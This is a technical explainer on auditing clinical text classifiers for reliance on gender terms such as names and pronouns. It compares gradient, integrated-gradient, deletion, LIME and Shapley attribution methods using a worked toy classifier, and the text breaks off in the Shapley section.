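# Tracing how names, pronouns and other gender terms drive the predictions of clinical text classifiers

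## Clinical notes, gender terms and what it means for a classifier to rely on them

A clinical text classifier is a program that takes clinicians' notes about a patient and predicts a category, such as whether the patient has an anxiety disorder or how urgently an emergency department should see them. Developers train it on past notes with known outcomes, and it learns whatever word patterns accompanied each outcome. Free text matters most in mental health care, where it is the primary source of information, according to Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025). Many of the words in a note describe symptoms and treatments. Others, such as "she" or "Emily", mainly indicate that the person is a girl or a woman. Researchers can test whether these gender terms change a classifier's predictions in several ways, from calculations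 inside the model to rewriting the note with the patient's gender changed.

The literature uses "sex" and "gender" loosely. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, is more careful than most. It uses "sex" for a binary label that reflects sex assigned at birth as recorded in clinical datasets, and states that this leaves out gender identity, gender expression and intersex variation. A gender term is less precise than that label, since it shows only how the writer of the note referred to someone.

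### From note to probability

Most current classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network also used in chatbots. Software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token receives an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that the model learned in training. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts a token's numbers using those of other tokens. The "she" in "she denies chest pain" therefore ends up with different numbers from the "she" in "she drove him to the clinic".

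After the last layer, one list has to stand for the whole note. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, took the list that belongs to a special marker token and attached a small classification layer to it. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, likewise added a final linear layer to BERT, a widely used transformer from Google. Such a layer produces a logit, the raw score for a class. For a yes-or-no question, a logit z becomes a probability p by the formula

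p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a logit of 1 gives 0.73 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. With more than two classes, the model produces one logit for each, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. A cut-off then turns the probability into a decision. Ive and colleagues counted a child as an anxiety case if the probability was 0.5 or above.

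The measured effect of an edit depends on which of these quantities a researcher records. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the probability, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about 0.01. An edit can also change both the logit and the probability without changing the predicted class.

Length limits also matter, because a gender term in text that the software cuts off has no effect on the prediction. BERT and many of its relatives accept at most 512 tokens, which clinical documents often exceed. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer clinical model that accepts up to 8,192. Ive and colleagues used a model that accepts 4,096 tokens but gave it only 1,000, because longer inputs brought no further improvement, even though each child's combined notes averaged nearly 4,000 words.

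BERT and the models just mentioned are encoders, which process each token using the text on both sides of it. Chatbots usually run on decoders, which use only the text before each token and generate text one token at a time. A decoder can also classify a note if the user puts the note into a prompt and asks for one of a fixed set of labels. For a related task, Landi and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3, a decoder with 70 billion parameters, to sort snippets of notes into stigmatizing, privileging and neutral language, and mapped its written answers to the three labels. GatorTron, an encoder about two hundred times smaller, did better once they had trained it on labelled examples, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 on obstetric notes. A company that sells access to a prompted model may show customers only the written answer, so they can't study its use of gender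 terms with methods that need the logits or the model's internal numbers.

### The words that reveal gender, and whose gender they reveal

Pronouns and names are the obvious gender terms. Ive and colleagues counted only first and last names and the pronouns "he", "she", "his", "her", "him" and "hers", which together made up about 3% of the words in the children's notes. The longer list in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) includes the titles "Mr." and "Ms." and nouns such as "woman" and "father". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice, adds forms typical of medical writing: "52-year-old male", the shorthand "28F", and an explicit gender field at the top of the record. Such shorthand is hard to test because deleting "56F" from a note removes the patient's age along with her gender.

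Minot and colleagues derived their list of gender terms from MIMIC-III, a large research collection of hospital records. They compared how often each word occurs in the notes of male and female patients, and ranked the words by how much they contributed to the difference. Pronouns ranked near the top, as expected, and so did "gentleman", "husband", "daughter", "hysterectomy" and "scrotum". "Husband" denotes a man but usually indicates that the patient is a woman. "Hysterectomy" indicates a patient's sex about as reliably as a pronoun does, but it is also part of their medical history, so deleting it changes the clinical case that the note describes. Other words, called proxies, predict gender without being gender terms. Ive and colleagues give the example of "football" and "cheerleading".

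A pronoun in a clinical note may not refer to the patient. In a child's record, "she" may refer to the child, the mother or a nurse who rang the family. The notes that Ive and colleagues used included telephone encounters, in which a parent was presumably often on the line. If a classifier responds to "she" in a boy's notes, it may be responding to a sign that his mother was closely involved in his care rather than to his gender.

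Software can try to work out which person each mention in a text refers to, a task known as coreference resolution. *A Rule Based Solution to Co-reference Resolution in Clinical Text* (Chen, Hinote and Chen, 2025) describes a system of hand-written rules for hospital documents. The system counts the masculine and feminine pronouns in a note and assumes that the more frequent type matches the patient's gender. Where a sentence mentions people only by pronoun, it links each pronoun of that gender to the patient, and any other pronoun to the nearest earlier mention that is not a pronoun. These rules are sensible for an adult's discharge summary, but in a girl's record they would often assign the mother's "she" to the girl. The system could also get a boy's gender wrong if his record contains many remarks about his mother.

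More elaborate software does not always help. *Extracting Family History Information From Electronic Health Records* discusses a note in which the patient's mother is healthy at 63 and the next sentence begins "Her father died at age 48". A system with coreference resolution took "her" to mean the mother and recorded the death as the maternal grandfather's. A simpler system got it right because it treated every relative as the patient's own. For ambiguous cases, the paper recommends assuming that relatives are described in relation to the patient.

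Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, searched hospital notes for words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary" and then read the matches by hand, because some referred to relatives or came from template text. They also show that a pronoun can be wrong even when it refers to the patient, as in a note that calls a transgender woman "she" and then "he". The structured gender field cannot settle such cases, since it often holds sex assigned at birth. AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recorded visit, can also introduce errors. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), users complained of incorrect pronouns and of confusion between the histories of patients and caregivers.

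### Why names are hard to study

Hospitals in the United States cannot legally share clinical notes until names and other details that identify patients have been removed. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients of a Boston hospital, with three underscores in place of each identifier. Pronouns and words like "husband" remain, so researchers can use these notes as they are to study how a word like "she" affects a classifier's predictions, but not how a patient's name does.

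The blanks also prevent a classifier trained on MIMIC from learning links between patients' names and their outcomes. If its prediction changes when a researcher types "Emily" into a blank, the change probably comes from earlier training on other text. Sounack and colleagues argue that generic tags similarly keep a model from learning how names and other identifiers are used in context, so they added collections with realistic invented identifiers, such as the radiology reports of CheXpert Plus. *Deidentified Medical Text*, a set of 2,434 nursing notes that they used only for evaluation, also replaces real identifiers with invented ones, but it is tiny compared with MIMIC. For research on gender, such surrogate names are useful only if they keep the gender of the originals.

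That leaves two main options. A team with access to private records can work with the real names, as Ive and colleagues did at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, running all their models on local machines, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. The other option is to invent names. Lim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Annotated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a study on deidentification of names*, turned 100 discharge summaries into templates and filled them from 16 sets of names, which produced 16,000 notes. They wanted to test whether name-removal software works less well for some groups, but the templates would also suit tests of a classifier. They marked each name slot as M, F or A, where A means that the nearby text does not reveal the person's gender. The name may therefore be the only local clue to gender in an A slot, whereas in an F slot it repeats what a pronoun or title already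 shows.

Invented names pose a further problem because a name can suggest more than gender. Lim and colleagues also varied the race, popularity and decade associated with names, and found that the most popular names in the United States were all associated with White people. Replacing "Emily" with a carelessly chosen man's name could change the patient's apparent race or swap a common name for a rare one. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assign triage levels in emergency departments, draws its names from pools sorted by gender and race. As a control, it also replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another Black woman's name, to measure how much the output changes when the name changes but the gender does not.

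### Three claims that people run together

The claim that an anxiety classifier is biased against girls could mean that the model relies on gender terms, that it makes more errors for girls, or that its use of gender is medically wrong. Each meaning requires different evidence.

A classifier relies on gender terms if its output changes when those terms change and the rest of the note does not. Reliance concerns how the model computes its answer, and a researcher can test for it on a single note without knowing the correct diagnosis. The test does require a comparison that keeps the clinical content fixed, and *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that few studies have designs that allow this.

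Disparity is a difference in error rates between groups of patients. Measuring it requires many patients with known diagnoses, and the result does not show which words were responsible. On average, Ive and colleagues' models missed anxiety 9 percentage points more often in girls than in boys. But the boys' notes were also about 500 words longer and came partly from different clinics, so the gap alone is not evidence that the models used "she".

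*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) discusses formal versions of both ideas. Anti-classification requires that a model make no explicit use of gender or its proxies, and classification parity requires equal error rates. A model can meet one requirement and fail the other. A classifier that ignores every gender term will still miss more girls than boys if girls' notes describe anxiety in words that were rare in the training data. A model that uses "she" to correct for this problem might achieve equal error rates but would violate anti-classification. The paper argues that imposing either requirement can harm the groups it was meant to protect.

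Whether relying on gender terms is medically wrong depends on what the classifier is for. A classifier that suggests diagnoses for abdominal pain should respond to the patient's sex, because ovarian disease and complications of pregnancy should be considered only for female patients. But a classifier that predicts how soon the same patient should get pain relief could learn from past records to give women lower priority because of the word "she", without clinical justification. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* found that women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first dose, although the sexes differed minimally in triage category, pain score and final diagnosis. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* cites many studies in which women received less or later pain relief, but also some emergency department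 studies that found no difference or the reverse.

Researchers usually set aside cases in which gender is clinically relevant. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves 22 cases out of its gender comparisons, including pregnancy-related, ovarian, testicular and prostate complaints. *Compared to What?* (2026) filters out medical exam questions of this kind and counts any response to a change of gender in the rest as inappropriate. This works for clear cases. Anxiety is harder, because some differences between girls and boys may be biological, while others come from how clinicians write or from misdiagnosis. A classifier's output does not show which of these differences it reflects. Ive and colleagues would preserve the biological differences, reduce those caused by writing style or frequency of visits, and correct those caused by faulty diagnosis.

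### A toy classifier

An example with three words is small enough to check by hand. Imagine an anxiety classifier that responds only to "worry", "Emily" and "she". Let w be 1 if the note contains "worry" and 0 if it does not, and let e and s do the same for "Emily" and "she". The logit is

−2 + 2w + g, where g = e + s − es.

Subtracting the product es keeps the two gender terms from counting twice. When both are present, g is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as with either one alone, so one female cue is enough. A real model could easily behave in a similar way, since a name and a pronoun often carry the same information about a patient.

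| "worry" | Gender terms present | g | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | "Emily" and "she" | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| yes | only one of them | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| yes | neither | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| no | one or both | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| no | neither | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

For the note "Emily feels constant worry and she sleeps badly", the logit is 1 and the probability of anxiety is 0.73. Removing the two gender terms ("Patient feels constant worry and sleeps badly") lowers the logit to 0 and the probability to 0.50. If the classifier counts any probability of at least 0.5 as anxiety, the child is still classed as an anxiety case, so a researcher who recorded only the predicted class would see no change.

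This classifier relies on gender terms, and its formula shows the size of the effect. This makes the classifier convenient for checking faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what a model computes. We cannot tell from the formula whether the classifier makes more errors for girls, which would depend on the children and their notes, or whether a girl's worry should count for more than a boy's.

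## Gradient methods for scoring words

An attribution score estimates how much one word contributed to one prediction. Gradient methods calculate these scores by measuring how sensitive the model's output is to each word's embedding. An auditor needs the model's weights, but the calculation is fast because one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, gives the gradients for every token in the note.

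### From a gradient to a score

In the standard size of BERT, the embedding of "she" in "she denies chest pain" is a list of 768 numbers, and the gradient of the logit with respect to that embedding is another list of 768. Each number in the gradient is the rate at which the logit would change if the matching number in the embedding rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. To score the word, a researcher has to turn the gradient into a single number.

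An example with a two-number embedding shows how much the choice of method matters. Let the embedding of "she" be (0.5, −1) and the gradient (2, 1). The gradient norm is the gradient's length, √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in the embedding, whatever their direction. Because a norm is never negative, it does not show whether "she" raises or lowers the predicted risk.

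Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. Here the score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The idea comes from linear models, in which a word's coefficient times its value is exactly what the word adds to the output. *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (2025) scored phrases this way for a linear text classifier. In such a model an absent phrase has the value 0, so the score compares the phrase with its absence. The score can't be read this way for embeddings, because an embedding of zeros doesn't represent an absent word.

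Now suppose that the embedding of "he" is (−0.5, −1) and that the gradient is the same everywhere. Replacing "he" with "she" raises the logit by 2, although gradient times input gave "she" a score of 0. In a man's note, the same method would give "he" a score of −2, so an auditor who applied it only to women's notes would miss the pronoun's effect.

Such disagreements occur in real models. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show word scores for a film-review classifier on a sentence that contains the name "eastwood". The name ranks highest by gradient norm, lowest by gradient times input, and in the middle by integrated gradients. The researchers point out that a developer who suspected that the model linked names to the label would not know whether this example counted for or against the suspicion.

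### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the input note. If the output has already levelled off there, the gradient is close to zero even for a word that did much to raise the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this problem, called saturation, with the function 1 − exp(−5x). The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

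Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a reference input x′, such as a blank note of the same length.
2. Move every embedding in a straight line from its value in the reference input to its value in the real note x, in small steps.
3. Calculate the gradient at each step and take the average.
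4. Multiply each entry of the average gradient by the distance that the matching number travelled, and add up the results for each word.

For a single number i in an embedding, with F as the model's output, the formula is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real note. The scores of all the words add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the note and the reference input. This property is called completeness.

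The toy classifier from the previous section, which detects a girl from either "Emily" or "she", shows how the methods differ. Its logit is −2 + 2w + e + s − es, and w, e and s are all 1 in the note about Emily's worry. The gradients for "Emily" (1 − s) and "she" (1 − e) are both 0 because the note contains both words, while the gradient for "worry" is 2. Gradient times input gives the same scores because all three inputs are 1.

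With an empty note as the reference input, integrated gradients raises w, e and s together from 0 to 1. When all three equal α, the gradient for "Emily" is 1 − α. This averages 0.5 over the path, so "Emily" scores 0.5, as does "she". "Worry" again scores 2. The three scores sum to 3, which is the difference between the note's logit of 1 and the empty note's logit of −2.

Removing both gender terms lowers the logit by 1, so the classifier does use the child's gender. An auditor who relied on the plain gradient would wrongly report that it doesn't. The plain gradient shows only that weakening "she" slightly has no effect while "Emily" is in the note.

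An auditor using integrated gradients would report that gender terms account for 1 of the 3 points that separate this note from an empty one. This is a fair summary, but an individual score of 0.5 is easy to misread, because deleting gender terms lowers the logit by either 0 or 1.

The even split comes from the straight-line path. If the path introduced "Emily" first and "she" afterwards, "Emily" would score 1 and "she" would score 0, with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on the ground that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and offer new sets of axioms that only this method satisfies. Such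 axioms justify a way of dividing credit, but they don't show that a word's share predicts what happens when someone edits the word.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. With Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, "Emily" scores 0 with one step, 0.45 with ten and 0.49 with fifty. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the sum each time. To calculate the error, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, divide the gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference in output by that difference. For the toy classifier with ten steps, the scores sum to 2.9 instead of 3, an error of about 3%.

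The method can reveal names that nobody thought to look for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the model treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### What to compare the note with

Completeness holds for every reference input, so it does not help researchers choose one. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which switching from a reference of zeros to one of average values reversed the sign of most features' scores for the same input. They do not consider this a defect in itself, since each reference corresponds to a different comparison, but they say researchers must state which one they used.

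Sundararajan and colleagues recommended using embeddings of zeros as the reference input for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a complete lack of importance, though they acknowledged that an all-zero input is not a valid text. However, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients highlighted no discernible pattern in an example, and suggests that the zero reference was the main cause.

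The usual alternatives are two of the model's special tokens. Software uses the padding token to fill short texts to a fixed length, and the mask token to hide words that the model must predict during its initial training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the mask, arguing that the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also recommends the mask, but suggests the opposite reason, that training may have altered the padding embedding. Its measurements are more useful than either explanation. For texts of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 when every token was a mask and 1.12 when every token was padding. For a text of one token, it was about 1.4 in both cases.

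A reference output near zero is convenient because the scores then add up to roughly the classifier's output for the text. But it is not necessarily neutral, since a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, which is very high for a rare diagnosis. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) had the reverse problem in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, with a classifier that judges whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. The classifier gave their padding reference an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, while 41.5% of the studies in their sample were. They warn that starting so low may inflate the scores of words associated with rigour. The toy classifier's empty note has the same problem, with a probability of 12%.

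Prompted decoders present a further difficulty because, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they have no trained equivalent of the mask and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Even for BERT, a note made up entirely of masks is unusual, because its pretraining hid only a small share of the words in each passage.

For questions about gender, a better reference is often the same note with the other gender's terms. In the toy example, the auditor would replace "Emily" with a boy's name and "she" with "he". The boy's name and "he" have no effect on this classifier's logit. "Worry" is the same in both notes, so it scores exactly 0. "Emily" and "she" score 0.5 each, and their sum of 1 is the full effect of the swap on the logit.

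An empty reference can get this total wrong when gender changes the weight of a symptom. Suppose a different classifier has the logit −2 + 2w + ws, so "she" matters only in a note that mentions worry. Replacing "she" with "he" in such a note lowers the logit by 1. Integrated gradients from an empty note assigns only 0.5 to "she" and the other 0.5 to "worry", because the extra point requires both words. With the swapped note as the reference, "she" gets the full 1.

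The two notes have to line up token by token, so the replacement name should have as many tokens as the original. The integration path also runs through points between "she" and "he" that match no word the model was trained on. Neither problem affects the total change in the model's output, which the auditor can measure without gradients by running the model on both notes. Integrated gradients only divides this total among the words. The total itself is direct evidence that the model relies on the gender terms, provided that the swap leaves the clinical content unchanged.

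*Sequential Integrated Gradients* proposes another reference, which masks only the word being scored and leaves every other word in place. This keeps the inputs close to real text, but for gender terms it has the same problem as the plain gradient. When the method scores either "Emily" or "she", the other word remains in the note, so both get 0. The method also gives up completeness, as Aghababaei and colleagues note.

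| Method and reference input | "worry" | "Emily" | "she" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, empty note | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, same note with a boy's name and "he" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Rare names and repeated pronouns

BERT's tokenizer splits uncommon words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. A common name like "Emily" may be a single token, while a rarer one may take three or four. If the pieces of a rare name score 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, their sum is 0.3, their average is 0.1 and the sum of their absolute values is 0.9. Only the plain sum preserves completeness. Averaging makes rare names look less influential than common ones, and adding absolute values or gradient norms makes them look more influential. Since the popularity of a name is related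 to race, the wrong method of combining scores could create an apparent racial difference in how a classifier uses names.

Splitting can also help. If the software cuts "56F" into "56" and "F", a researcher can score the patient's age and gender separately.

Pronouns have the opposite problem, since they are short but frequent. At the rate that Ive and colleagues found in children's notes, a 1,000-word passage would contain about 30 names and pronouns. If any one of these is enough to make a classifier like the toy one add 1 to the logit, integrated gradients from an empty note gives each of them 1/30, or about 0.03. Every "she" would then rank far below "worry", which scores 2, even though the gender terms together add half as much to the logit as "worry" does.

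Common ways of summarising scores would hide this effect. *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure* (2025), which analysed coded patient records, took the highest score among repeated entries for the same diagnosis or medication. For pronouns, that method would give 0.03. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025) counted how often each code or medication ranked in the top 10% of a patient's record and divided by how often it occurred, so that codes would not look important just for being common. This is reasonable for diagnoses, but "she" would rarely reach the top 10% because so many copies share the credit. For an audit of gender, the sum over all the gender terms in a note is more informative.

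### Signs, logits and probabilities

A signed score shows the direction of an effect, such as whether "she" raises or lowers a girl's predicted risk of anxiety, which usually matters in an audit. But averaging signed scores over many notes can hide effects. If "she" scores 0.5 in half of the notes and −0.5 in the other half, the average is 0, although the word matters in every note. Absolute scores avoid this because they never cancel out, but for the same reason, small random scores on 30 pronouns add up to something that looks like an effect. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) instead discards the sign by taking the norm of the integrated gradients for each token. A researcher who uses unsigned scores should at least compare the pronouns with equally common words, such as "and" or "the".

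The choice between logit and probability mostly affects comparisons between notes. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.20 at a logit of 1 and 0.007 at a logit of 5. If a pronoun had the same effect on the logit in two such notes, it would score about 30 times lower in the note where the model is more confident. Integrated gradients reduces this difference by averaging gradients along the path. For the toy note and an empty reference, the scores on the probability scale are 0.42 for "worry" and 0.10 each for "Emily" and "she". They add up to the rise in probability from 0.12 to 0.73.

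Logits have a drawback when there are several classes. If "she" raised the logits of all five triage levels equally, it would get a positive score for each level without changing any probabilities. A researcher can avoid this by scoring the difference between two logits, such as those for "urgent" and "non-urgent". Bastings and colleagues mention a similar argument for using probabilities. In 2021, they knew of no study that had measured how much the choice between logits and probabilities matters.

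### Clinical uses

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, applied integrated gradients to the admission notes of intensive care patients. They trained a model on 9,989 patients to predict death in hospital. It used the notes, processed by a clinical version of BERT, and a table of variables such as age, gender and vital signs. The model's AUROC is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The AUROC was 0.838 with both sources, 0.701 with the notes alone and 0.790 with the table alone.

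The team scored every token in the test patients' notes and extracted the high-scoring ones. "Failure" and "pain" came first among the words they considered clinically meaningful. Others included "pneumonia", "fall" and "shock". They acknowledge that the scores don't account for negation, so "fall" may come from a note that rules out a fall.

To make the results easier to read, they excluded numbers, separators and tokens of one or two characters. This filter affects male and female terms differently, though it seems harmless for a study of mortality. It removes "he", "Mr", "Ms" and the shorthand "M" and "F", but keeps "she", "his", "him", "her" and "Mrs". A reader who found "she" in a list filtered this way might conclude that the model used only female terms, when the list could not include "he", the most common male pronoun.

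It isn't clear how Gao and colleagues applied the filter, because they also list "in" and "to" among the common words with high scores. They grouped these words and "with" as unlikely to distinguish between prognoses, and pronouns could easily have been put in the same group. They also ranked words from high to low and interpreted low values as a sign of little importance, but a word that strongly lowered the predicted risk of death would have a large negative score and rank at the bottom. The main text does not state the reference input. Gender was also in the table, so the model could have used it without relying on pronouns. The published ranking therefore provides no real evidence on whether the model relied on gender terms in the notes.

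Several clinical studies from 2025 and 2026 have used integrated gradients on coded records, which contain no pronouns. *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, uses a reference input of padding tokens that keeps the original timing of each visit, so the scores reflect the codes and not their dates. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) scored medical concept codes in a sample of 5,000 ward patients. It summed each code's scores across all its appearances, then adjusted for frequency.

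*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes one advantage of integrated gradients over deleting entries one at a time. Deletion takes more runs of the model as the record grows, whereas the number of runs for integrated gradients depends only on the number of steps. A 1,000-token note would need 1,000 deletions but perhaps 50 steps, although each run still takes longer on a longer note.

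The death certificates in *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* (Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) come closer to a test of gender terms. The team turned coded American certificates into sentences such as "Female, 55 years: (Acute myocardial infarction) due to (Hypertension)", and a BERT model predicted the underlying cause of death with 99% accuracy. They calculated signed scores with integrated gradients, combined the tokens into words and examined six certificates, three of which the model had classified wrongly. In one cancer case, "prostate" scored higher than "malignant neoplasm", which makes sense because many cancers share the second phrase. Their discussion does not mention the scores of "Female" and "Male". These certificates avoid most of the difficulties of clinical notes, because the word for the person's sex always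 comes first and its score is not split with pronouns. Averaging that word's score separately for each cause of death would show where the model might be using it, and replacing "Female" with "Male" in the same certificates would show whether the predictions change.

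## Scoring words by deleting them

Deletion methods remove words from a note, rerun the classifier and record how much its output changes. They don't require access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can use them on a commercial classifier that returns only a probability. The result depends heavily on which words the auditor removes together and on what, if anything, replaces them.

### One gender term or all of them

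Single-word deletion gives word i the score

a_i = f(x) − f(x without i),

where f(x) is the model's output for the whole note. Scoring every word in a note of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model.

The main weakness of this method is that it can give a score of 0 to words that affect the prediction, when those words carry the same information. This happens in the toy classifier from the earlier sections. Its logit is −2 + 2w + e + s − es, which comes to 1 for the note "Emily feels constant worry and she sleeps badly". Deleting "worry" lowers the logit to −1, so "worry" scores 2. Deleting only "Emily" or only "she" changes nothing, because the remaining word still indicates a girl, so both words score 0. Deleting both lowers the logit by 1.

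Real notes contain far more repetition. If any one of 30 names and pronouns is enough for the classifier, each single deletion leaves 29 others, so an auditor who deletes them one at a time finds no effect. Even if each extra pronoun adds a little, but less than the one before, the single-word scores will add up to less than the effect of deleting all the words together.

Group deletion removes all the gender terms at once and compares the two outputs:

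G = f(x) − f(x without any gender term).

Deleting all the listed terms together takes only two runs. It directly tests whether the classifier uses the set as a whole, because no listed term remains to make up for the missing ones. An incomplete list weakens the test. If Emily's note also contains "daughter" and the classifier treats that word as another sufficient cue, deleting only "Emily" and "she" leaves the logit at 1.

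Group deletion can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a child patient's name raises a classifier's logit by 1 and "she" lowers it by 1, perhaps because "she" often refers to the child's mother. Deleting both words then leaves the logit unchanged, even though each word affects it.

Running both tests also shows how the terms combine. Consider a second toy classifier that adds a point only if the note contains both "Emily" and "she", with the logit −2 + 2w + es. Deleting either word lowers the logit by 1, and so does deleting both, so the single-word scores add up to twice the effect of deleting both. Single-word scores understate the total effect when gender terms can substitute for each other and overstate it when the terms have an effect only in combination.

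Both tests compare a note that reveals the child's gender with one that reveals less about it. To compare a girl with a boy, a researcher has to replace the female terms with male ones.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which deletes many random combinations of words and fits a simple model to the results. It works as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of the note, each with a random set of words removed.
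2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The fit chooses an intercept b and coefficients β to minimise

Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − (b + Σ_i β_i z_i)]².

Here z_i is 1 if copy z contains word i and 0 otherwise. The output f(z) is normally a probability. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as D grows. Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the number of words with non-zero coefficients to keep the explanation short.

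In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it depended on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often. Ive and colleagues likewise chose LIME for the children's anxiety study to check which words their models relied on.

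For the toy classifier, it is possible to use every combination of the three relevant words instead of a random sample. There are eight, and if they all have equal weight, the best linear fit to the logit is

−1.75 + 2w + 0.5e + 0.5s.

"Emily" gets 0.5 because adding it raises the logit by 1 when "she" is absent and by 0 when "she" is present, an average of 0.5. The linear fit gives the full note a logit of 1.25 instead of 1 because no linear model can reproduce the product es.

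LIME's default weights give a different result. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives a formula for the scores that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows, for models that respond to the presence or absence of words. For the eight-word note about Emily, the formula gives "Emily" and "she" about 0.34 each if LIME is fitted to the logit. The weights count copies with few deletions more heavily, and when one gender term is deleted from such a copy, the other is usually still there. LIME therefore partly shares single-word deletion's problem with redundant words, and the two scores add up to 0.69, whereas group deletion gives 1.

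According to LIME's documentation, the text version by default removes all occurrences of a word together. Twenty occurrences of "she" therefore count as one feature, which solves the problem of repetition for that word. But "her" and "Emily" are separate features, so a copy of the note without "she" will often still contain them. Capitalized "She" probably also counts as a separate word unless the researcher lower-cases the note first.

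With the alternative setting, the software scores each position separately and puts the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" in place of each deleted word. The documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order, which includes practically every transformer. ferret, a library that runs several explanation methods, calls LIME with this setting. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses another version, which replaces every occurrence of a chosen word with the token for unknown words. Two studies may therefore both report a LIME score for "she" after making quite different edits to the text.

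By default, LIME treats any unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as one word, so it can only keep or remove the shorthand "28F" whole. In the MIMIC notes, the three underscores that replace each identifier also count as a word. LIME therefore removes all of these placeholders in a note at once, whether they stood for the patient's name or something else.

Finally, the software returns only ten words by default. If "she" is missing from the list, its score may still be well above zero, and several gender terms just below the cut-off could together have a large effect on the prediction.

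### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Applied to a note, it is the average change in output when a word is added, over all the orders in which the words could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula, which for a note with the set of words N can be written as

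φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S is a set of words already in the note, |S| is the number of words in it, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

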